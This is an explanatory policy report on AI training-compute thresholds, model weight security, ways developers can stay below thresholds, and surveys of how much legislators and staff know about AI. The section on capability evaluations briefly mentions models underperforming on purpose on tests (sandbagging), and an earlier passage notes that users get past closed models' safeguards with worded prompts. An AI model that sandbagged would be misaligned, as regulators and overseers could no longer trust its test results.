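# Explaining Compute Thresholds and Model Weight Security to Lawmakers

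## What lawmakers are asked to understand

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on developers who train a model using more than a stated amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, and was 10^26 in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of these rules also require developers to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Most of the legislators who vote on such provisions, the staff who draft them, the officials who apply them and the journalists who report on them have no technical background. They don't need to know many facts, but a few of those facts are easy to get wrong.

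### Models, weights and training

A current AI model is a computer program built around a very large set of stored numbers called weights. The program converts a user's question into numbers and combines them with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding. It passes the results through successive layers of similar arithmetic, then turns the final result into words or an image. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of billions of weights.

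A computer sets a model's weights through training, without a programmer choosing them one by one. It runs an example through the model, measures how far the output missed, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to more examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the first and most compute-intensive stage, pre-training. In this stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model with less computing, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

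Engineers call running a trained model inference. When someone asks for a travel plan, the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer without changing them. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule that counts only training computation leaves out the computation used to produce answers.

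A model is also different from the system that uses it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. One company's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model, so a duty on "the model" and one on "the system" can apply to different firms.

### Using a model and holding its weights

Most people use a model through a website or an app. Programmers often use an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Either way, users receive the model's output while the weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, or fix a flaw for every user at once.

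A person who has a copy of the weights needs none of that machinery. Under Executive Order 14110, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, studied what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. It said that anyone can then customise the model, typically with far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one would take. They may teach it a neglected language or remove its safeguards. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model and cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Users can also run the model on their own machines or on rented ones, which helps a hospital that wants to keep patient records in-house but makes misuse harder to monitor.

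The difference between open and closed models is a matter of degree. Users of closed models sometimes get past the safeguards with carefully worded prompts, and some developers let customers train a model further through an API without releasing its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from no outside access to full publication of weights, data and code. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. A legislator who wants to exempt "open source AI" has to decide which of these the term covers.

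Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer did not choose it and the thief is free to remove the safeguards. Rules on protecting weights exist for this reason, as do the security levels specialists use to grade that protection.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one calculation with numbers that have a decimal point, such as 3.5 × 7.1. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Training compute is like miles travelled, and FLOP/s is like miles per hour.

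*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example of how to calculate training compute. Nvidia's A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run. Dividing a legal threshold by the same figure gives the number of weeks one chip would need to reach it.

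| Operations | Read aloud | One A100 at full rated speed | 10,000 A100s at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | a trillion trillion (one septillion) | about 100 years | about 4 days |
| 10^25 | ten trillion trillion (ten septillion) | about 1,000 years | about 37 days |
| 10^26 | a hundred trillion trillion (a hundred septillion) | about 10,000 years | about a year |

Real chips run below their rated speed, so the true times are longer.

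The small raised number, the exponent, counts the zeros. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation, which is easy to miss because 25 and 26 differ by only 4%. The European threshold of 10^25 is therefore a tenth of the former American threshold of 10^26, and 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes roughly twenty months.

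The units cause more trouble than the exponents because the usual abbreviations are nearly identical. "FLOPs" with a small s means a number of operations, while "FLOPS" with a capital S means operations per second. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a policy paper, warns readers not to confuse them, but even specialists do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as often measured in operations per second, then lists thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 that make sense only as totals. In an online discussion, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs*, a researcher who had helped to measure training compute complained that readers often mistook the totals for a measure of performance. The same discussion put the fastest supercomputer of the day at about 10^18 FLOP/s. If a threshold of 10^26 were read as a speed, only a machine a hundred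 million times faster would reach it, so the rule would apply to nobody.

Context does not always reveal when someone has confused total operations with operations per second. Executive Order 14110 used both measures. Its threshold for training runs was a total, while its reporting requirement for computing clusters depended on capacity per second, as Heim and Koessler note. The word "compute" is also ambiguous, since people use it for the chips, their speed and the total number of operations.

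Counting conventions and units can also cause smaller misunderstandings. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, so it doubles published figures that count the pair as one. A factor of two is minor compared with a factor of ten, but it could move a borderline model across a legal threshold. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of competition between states, uses the "petaFLOPS-day", which is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 86,400 × 10^15 operations. Although the name contains a speed, the unit measures a total, just as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. A total of 10^25 operations is about 116,000 petaFLOPS-days.

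### Who has to understand it

A member of the US House of Representatives votes on farm subsidies, fighter aircraft, hospital payments and AI, and relies on staff for nearly all of it. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, gives an average of 15 staff per member's office, about eight of them in Washington. Some of those eight handle scheduling and press. The legislative assistants each cover several subjects, according to the website PolicyRisk, and draft bills, briefing papers and letters to constituents. Committee staff, who do much of the detailed work on bills and oversight, fell 38%, from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023.

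The staff who remain do less lawmaking than their predecessors. In *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021) analyzed 236,000 quarterly payroll records from 1,090 House offices and found that since the 1990s, members had shifted resources from legislative work to representing their constituents.

*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), a Congressional Management Foundation survey of senior congressional staff, found that 81% felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job and 54% were satisfied that staff knowledge and skills were adequate. These percentages are rough because only 138 people answered, 5% of those invited. In an earlier survey by the same foundation, cited in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, 6% of senior staff were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources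 to understand and deliberate on legislation, and 62% were dissatisfied.

Congressional staff are often asked to work on AI with little guidance. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains them, described the typical request in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*: "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." One draft federal framework released in June 2026 runs to nearly 270 pages. State legislators, many of whom sit for only part of the year, had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 48 states by the time the article appeared. Briefings sponsored by AI companies provide some of the missing guidance.

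Other introductory material can be thin. The Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written for new members of Congress and their staff, defines model weights but has no entry for FLOP or compute thresholds, although it summarises Executive Order 14110. The guide is a single page, which leaves little room for detail.

British offices are smaller still. Leticia García Martínez, who briefed parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. She rarely found anyone on these teams who could give AI significant time.

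Agency officials work with the law after it has passed. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models above the compute threshold must notify the European Commission. Officials there need to judge whether a company's compute figure is right, and as of 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring training compute. Officials have more time for the subject than a legislative assistant does, but they may not have enough colleagues. NTIA stated that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and effectively respond to many of the risks from foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

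Journalists have to explain "10^26 operations" in words their readers can understand, usually within a day and often while covering other subjects. Legislators and their staff are among those readers, so they can pick up a wrong unit from a news story.

### Three explanations for a badly designed rule

Suppose a law sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and a model trained with far less compute turns out to be dangerous. Why did the drafters choose that threshold?

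Lawmakers who set a poor compute threshold may have mistaken training compute for a direct measure of danger, when it is a proxy used because risk itself is hard to measure. Or they may have understood this and had other aims. Heim and Koessler point out that training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. A legislator may value that for its own sake, or because a company asked for it. The science may also have been too unsettled for anyone to offer a better number. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds as a first filter, but they concede that the risk from models at different amounts of compute is highly uncertain, so a low threshold may cover harmless models and a high one may miss harmful ones.

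Which explanation is right matters because a good briefing can correct only a misunderstanding. A drafter who was mistaken should change the text once someone explains the error, but one with other aims will keep it, perhaps with a new justification. If the science is unsettled, experts with no stake in the outcome will disagree, and a careful drafter will leave room to revise the number. More than one explanation can apply, as when the only account of the facts an overworked staffer hears is from a lobbyist with a clear interest.

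Some ignorance doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. Bengio and colleagues distinguish gaps in the science from "information asymmetries", where a developer knows what data it used, or how a model did on internal tests, and policymakers do not. Closing that gap takes disclosure rather than a tutorial on FLOP, and a company may have commercial reasons for withholding the information.

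Timing also complicates the judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early risk ineffective or harmful rules, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave the public exposed. A fair judgement depends on what drafters could have known when they wrote the text. A drafter who knowingly chose a rough number early did not misunderstand anything, even if later changes in how developers build models made the number look badly chosen.

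Using the wrong term doesn't prove that a threshold is badly designed, either. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives the wrong unit but still recommends compute as an initial metric for identifying models that deserve closer evaluation, as Heim and Koessler do. A senator who says "per second" in a hearing may still understand what the threshold is for.

Several kinds of evidence can help in choosing between these explanations. Surveys, interviews and briefing reports show what legislators and staff say they know, and experiments show whether better information changes officials' decisions. Testimony, lobbying disclosures and news archives show which claims were circulating, while successive drafts of a law show what its drafters changed and when. Technical analysis and counts of actual models show what a threshold measures and whom it covers.

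## Technical analysis: what a training-compute number says about a model

Anyone who knows how large a model is, and how much text its developer trained it on, can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words that the computer turns into numbers. To predict each token, the computer does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight it uses. Tracing the error back through the model to work out how to adjust each weight takes about four more operations per weight. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, which rarely matter when thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

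The word "active" matters because many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights for each token. Suppose the model in the example stored two trillion weights and used 500 billion of them for each token. A reader who took the two trillion figure from a press release would estimate the training compute at 4 × 10^26, four times too much.

Hardware records give a second estimate. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and gets 40% of that speed in practice because the chips spend time waiting for data. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^25 in about three days. An official can compare the two estimates. If the formula gives 10^25 but the chips ran for a month, the developer either also used them for other work or left something out of its report.

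The thresholds are easier to picture in dollars than in operations. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 what it would cost to reach each threshold on Nvidia's H100 chips. Clark assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, 40% utilisation and a low-precision number format that doubles the chip speed used above. A run of 10^26 operations came to 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million. Clark then added 50% for bugs and breakdowns, which gave $104 million for 10^26 operations and $10.4 million for 10^25.

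Those prices are now out of date. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $104 million price from early 2024 would fall to roughly $40 million by late 2026, and the $10.4 million price to roughly $4 million. These figures are extrapolations, and actual rents also depend on demand for the chips. The estimates also exclude salaries and any computing beyond the main run, so they are well below the full cost of developing a model.

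### Compute as a first filter

The formula gives an amount of arithmetic. Heim and Koessler link that amount to risk in three steps. First, researchers have measured "scaling laws", which are regular relationships between a model's training compute and its loss, meaning how badly it predicts text. Second, lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Third, a more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people come to rely on it.

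None of these steps is exact. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Supporters of compute thresholds favour training compute as a filter because a government can get the number early and check it. Companies plan expensive training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start, and a government can then require precautions during the run, such as protecting the weights from theft. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a test score, because a developer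 who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, while a developer who wants a low test score can train the model to do badly on the test.

Other laws use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Regulators use that number to decide where to look, though reaching it doesn't make a platform harmful. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work the same way. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would largely determine which safeguards the model needs. They would apply most AI rules, including those on hiring discrimination and copyright, regardless of compute.

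Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article written when GPT-4 was a leading model, conceded that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but pointed out that the frontier language models had up to that point consistently been those trained with the most compute.

### Hooker's case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, she headed Cohere's research lab. Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in how governments regulate them.

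Her most striking evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Within two years, the best scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77%. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. These results are good evidence that size is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence about compute, because a developer can train a small model on far more text. By the formula above, a model one-twentieth the size of another, trained on five times as many tokens, takes a quarter of the larger model's compute rather than a twentieth.

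Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. Justifying a particular threshold requires knowing how much compute it takes for a dangerous ability to appear. Scaling laws predict loss rather than specific abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has risen fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have changed erratically. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26.

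She also points to differences between models that total compute doesn't measure. Two models trained with the same compute get the same number even if only one was trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that serves many languages needs more compute than one that serves a single language, so a threshold may burden developers who widen access. Biological models need much less compute, and Executive Order 14110 gave them a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that amount without clearly posing a new kind of danger. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

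Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, of which compute would be at most one, and examine the top 5 to 10%. The EU already uses a relative threshold for the risk of poverty, set at 60% of median income. A moving threshold would keep up with the technology, but developers could not be sure before training whether a model would land in the top group, and Heim and Koessler value that certainty.

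Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them. They are partly right, since much of the essay attacks the idea that compute measures risk, an idea they also reject. But a threshold is useful as a first filter only if the models that matter exceed it. The actual disagreement is about how quickly developers will be able to train capable models with less compute than a fixed threshold.

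### Why compute and capability diverge

Better algorithms are one way to match last year's best model with less compute. A new architecture or training procedure can let the model learn more from each operation. If the compute needed for some ability halved every year, it would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about three years and four months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this steady gain in efficiency as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

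Regulators can't correct for algorithmic progress with a simple annual discount. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, the same technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient.

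The developer can also clean the data. Duplicate and low-quality pages take as many operations per token as good ones, but the model learns less from them. If the model reaches the same result with half the tokens, the formula gives half the compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a strong existing "teacher" model, saves more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that this and related ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch might then take 5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. The operations that trained the teacher don't count toward the student's total unless the law requires it.

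Reinforcement learning after pre-training also changes the relationship between compute and ability. The model attempts problems, for instance in mathematics or programming, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The extra operations this takes can add much more ability than the same number of operations in pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

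Because that share was so small, they recommended counting only pre-training. They added that scaling laws describe only pre-training, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has since grown in importance relative to pre-training, which weakens the case for leaving it out. Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count, because the model has to generate attempts to train on and the simple formula leaves out that work. Two honest engineers could therefore report different totals for the same model.

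Finally, the developer can use more computation when the model runs. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers so that another program can choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, an increase of 100,000 to a million times can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. Every answer requires the extra computation, so this method is better suited to someone who needs a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for one flaw in a bank's software, than to a company serving millions of people.

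OpenAI's o1 models combined the last two techniques in 2024. In the Hyperdimensional essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, policy analyst Dean Ball judged that two of the o1 models would probably have fallen outside a California bill meant for the next generation of frontier models. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs.

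In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California and New York both use 10^26 as their threshold, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). In 2024, Heim and Koessler had regarded it as a threshold for models beyond the frontier of the day. They had expected change to come gradually, and thought post-training improvements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. The 2026 models are not a clean test of that prediction, because McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

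With the same methods and data, more compute still generally produces a better model, and McCandlish himself called compute an important foundation of AI research. But a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations no longer corresponds to the same level of ability as when governments chose it.

### Loopholes and counting rules

Lawyers see some of these techniques as loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four that could keep a capable model below a threshold and proposed a change to the counting rules for each.

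| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Expanding a trained model with more parameters | 20% to 76% less training compute | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
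| Using extra computation when the model runs | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Take that computation into account |

The estimates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge drawing them from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The proposed rules would also lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. An official can check a count of operations against chip records, but can't use those records to find out how much compute a student model saved by learning from a teacher.

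Developers would use most of these techniques anyway, because they save money. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives them another reason. This probably matters most to a company whose next model would land just above the threshold, since a company far above it would have to give up too much to get below it. Heim and Koessler distinguish deliberate evasion from ordinary progress in efficiency, which is fair to developers, but either can keep a model below the threshold, so a regulator who wants to see the model might not get to.

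When a training run is split among several data centres, the total compute doesn't change, but each data centre's owner sees only part of it. The Hyperdimensional essay points out that if a rule requires data centres to identify customers above a certain amount of compute, anyone trying to evade it will know how small to make each piece. Splitting a run is technically hard because the chips have to exchange updated weights constantly. The essay treats the extreme case, training spread over home computers, as unlikely.

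Better counting rules would at least stop companies from choosing whichever total suits them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for such rules in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. One aim is to avoid discouraging responsible risk management. If the compute used to make a model safer counts towards the total, a developer close to the threshold has a reason to do less safety work.

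### Light duties, combined thresholds and tests

How much a poor proxy matters depends on what the law uses it for. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that a ban on deploying certain models would need careful analysis of costs and benefits. A duty to register a model with the government needs much less analysis, because if the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer only fills in unnecessary forms.

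This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too much, but only if the paperwork stays light and the number of models stays manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations and 81 would exceed 10^26, enough to strain the agencies that have to read the forms. A light duty also doesn't help with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, since its developer never registers.

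Combining compute with another measure can help, but the effect depends on whether a model must meet both thresholds or either one. A rule covering models above a compute threshold *and* above a certain cost would apply to fewer models than compute alone. That protects small firms, but the rule would still miss capable models trained with little compute. A rule covering models above a compute threshold *or* above a certain level of ability can cover those models, but it requires a way to measure ability, and compute was attractive because ability is difficult to measure.

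Capability evaluations measure something much closer to what legislators care about than training compute does. They may use standard sets of questions or experts who probe the model for dangerous skills. Heim and Koessler list several drawbacks of these evaluations. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. A test that finds no dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks one, since a more skilful tester might have found it. Companies can choose favourable tests, and a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Thorough testing takes considerable effort, and an outside body needs expertise and access to repeat it.

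Testing also comes too late for some purposes. Nobody can evaluate a model before training begins, so a law can't use test results to decide which companies must secure their computers in advance. A law can avoid this problem by using an easy measure early and a more difficult, more informative one later, as long as it has another way to cover models below the threshold.

### The missing consensus

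A legislator who hears from Heim and Koessler and then from Hooker has no obvious way to find out which view most specialists hold. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes producing evidence, summarising it, and establishing what experts agree on. Universities and companies produce the evidence and the International AI Safety Report summarises it, but Bommasani found no genuine mechanism for establishing consensus.

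In climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works to establish scientific consensus. Its authors meet repeatedly and debate to reach agreement instead of voting, and where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to try a similar process. The conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies. Bommasani acknowledges this conflict of interest but thinks the organisers can manage it. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI, but its role was still unclear when the paper appeared.

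Even if the science were settled, legislators would still have to choose a threshold by weighing the harmless models it would cover against the dangerous ones it would miss.

In the meantime, a briefing can report what both sides agree on. Heim and Koessler, like Hooker, would not use compute alone to decide how much risk a model poses, and all three think thresholds have to change as the technology does.

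### A short explanation for a briefing

An accurate explanation can fit in about a hundred words:

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to build an AI model. With similar methods, more compute usually produces a more capable model, and the developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Under the law, this figure determines which models receive closer scrutiny. The threshold can include harmless models and exclude dangerous ones. Developers also keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. The threshold therefore needs regular review, and the government needs another way to reach capable models below it.

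Crossing a compute threshold is a reason to examine a model, not a finding that the model is dangerous. Common summaries get this wrong, including "models above the line are dangerous." Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, compares judging a model's danger by its training compute to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the same wattage may be running through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Legislators who believe the summary may wonder why the law lets anyone sell such a model, or may attach penalties to crossing a threshold that justifies only a duty to report.

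Assuming that models below the threshold are safe is the more harmful mistake, because it discourages anyone from examining them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, names two conditions for a training threshold to work. Dangerous models must require large, monitored computing clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Drafters can't guarantee the second condition with a fixed number, because every improvement in training methods makes it less likely to hold. A weak model can also do harm when used for the wrong job, such as by summarising hospital records inaccurately, and other laws have to deal with that.

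Training compute measures how many operations were used to train a model, not how intelligent the model is. The total includes operations spent on duplicate web pages and inefficient methods, and it doesn't reflect what the model gained from learning from another model's answers or from extra time to reason. A staffer who ranked companies by training compute could easily place a wasteful developer above an efficient one with a better model.

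## Surveys, interviews and briefing reports: what legislators and staff know

It is hard to find out how many legislators would make these mistakes. Pollsters usually ask officials how well informed they feel or which policies they prefer. Reporters ask officials whether they use chatbots, and advocates who brief them describe what came up in the meetings. These sources give a rough picture of what officials know about AI in general, but much less information about what they know of compute thresholds and model weights.

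Officials are also hard to recruit for research. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state committee reports on AI in the United States, used no interviews for that reason and acknowledges that policymakers' personal views remain unknown.

### How informed officials feel

The largest survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), questioned 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out. About 52% said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, while 30% said they would feel adequately informed. Most (57%) thought it unlikely that they would have to make such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to read up on the subject.

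Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, so some officials favoured regulation while feeling unprepared to decide how to do it. These views are compatible, just as a mayor can want clean drinking water without knowing the legal limit for lead, as long as someone competent sets the limit.

British MPs were no more confident. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to *MP survey 2023* (2023) by Appraise, the AI policy network that commissioned the poll. UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reported that YouGov questioned 108 MPs and that 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI. Even if the 108 were a random sample, the 23% could be off by about eight points either way. The 2024 general election has since replaced many of the MPs.

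Questions like these measure confidence as much as knowledge. A legislator who believes that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is dangerous may feel well informed, while one who has read both Hooker's paper and Heim and Koessler's may feel less sure than before.

State legislators' knowledge matters more for compute thresholds, because California and New York have written thresholds into law. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, following up an earlier email experiment. They received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%, and none came from California. Staff could also fill in the form, so some respondents may have been aides. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in sex, chamber and length of service, but a larger share were Republicans. People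 who answer a survey about AI may also know more about it than those who don't respond.

Respondents rated how much they had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot", but the questionnaire did not test their factual knowledge. They also chose between waiting, because "we don't know enough about it yet", and regulating now, because of the risks of delay. About 65% chose regulating now, so most did not see gaps in knowledge as a reason to wait.

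Democrats and Republicans differ in whom they would consult about AI's ethical and social implications. Both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to, but Republicans consistently ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. A Democrat and a Republican who know equally little about training compute might therefore hear it explained first by different people, the Democrat by a professor and the Republican by a lobbyist.

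An Idaho law from 2019, which Jacobson and colleagues also studied, shows why it matters who explains a technical issue to legislators. The law opened pretrial risk-assessment software, which courts can use when deciding whom to release, to public inspection. The head of a trade association for bail insurers, who was central to drafting the bill, warned legislators about "black box technology". The worry was reasonable, but bail insurers also lose business when courts release defendants without bail. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. Its members may have understood the technical point and still have heard it from someone with a financial interest in the bill.

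More recent polls mostly measure preferences. In March 2026, 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered an anonymous poll described in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most used AI in their work, while 20% of the Democrats and 24% of the Republicans were undecided about which level of government should regulate it. The percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case one Democrat (7%) favoured state regulation.

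The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides polled wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. An aide can hold that view without knowing what either kind of rule would measure.

### Who uses AI in Congress

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never used AI or rarely did. "Heavens no," said Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it, and Maxine Waters couldn't remember whether she had. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI".

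Others use it constantly. Senator John Hickenlooper, who is 74, uses it "for everything" and couldn't believe that some senators don't. Representative Bobby Scott, 79, uses it every day. The article can't establish how common either habit is, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the 535 members of Congress and 50 governors, and reporters don't pick interviewees at random. It does show that several non-users hold powerful positions.

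*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that congressional staff use chatbots to write speeches, sort letters from constituents and draft amendments. Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers for the article, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal House and Senate policies. Most of the people interviewed didn't know their chamber's rules on AI. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which are in use.

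The use of AI in congressional offices makes it harder to judge what anyone in Congress knows. One Republican aide described a subcommittee that used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write members' questions. A senator who asks a precise question about FLOP may be reading a sentence that neither the senator nor an aide could explain. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed a summary of a defence amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded" and a time stamp, so presumably nobody had read it carefully.

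A staffer who doesn't know what a floating-point operation is can also ask a chatbot, and will often get a good answer in seconds. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert, but admits that "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct". Staff told the Post that the tools occasionally invent bills. An aide can look up a bill number to check it, but an aide who doesn't know the difference between a total number of operations and a speed is less likely to notice when a chatbot confuses them. The companies that make the chatbots also have an interest in how Congress regulates them.

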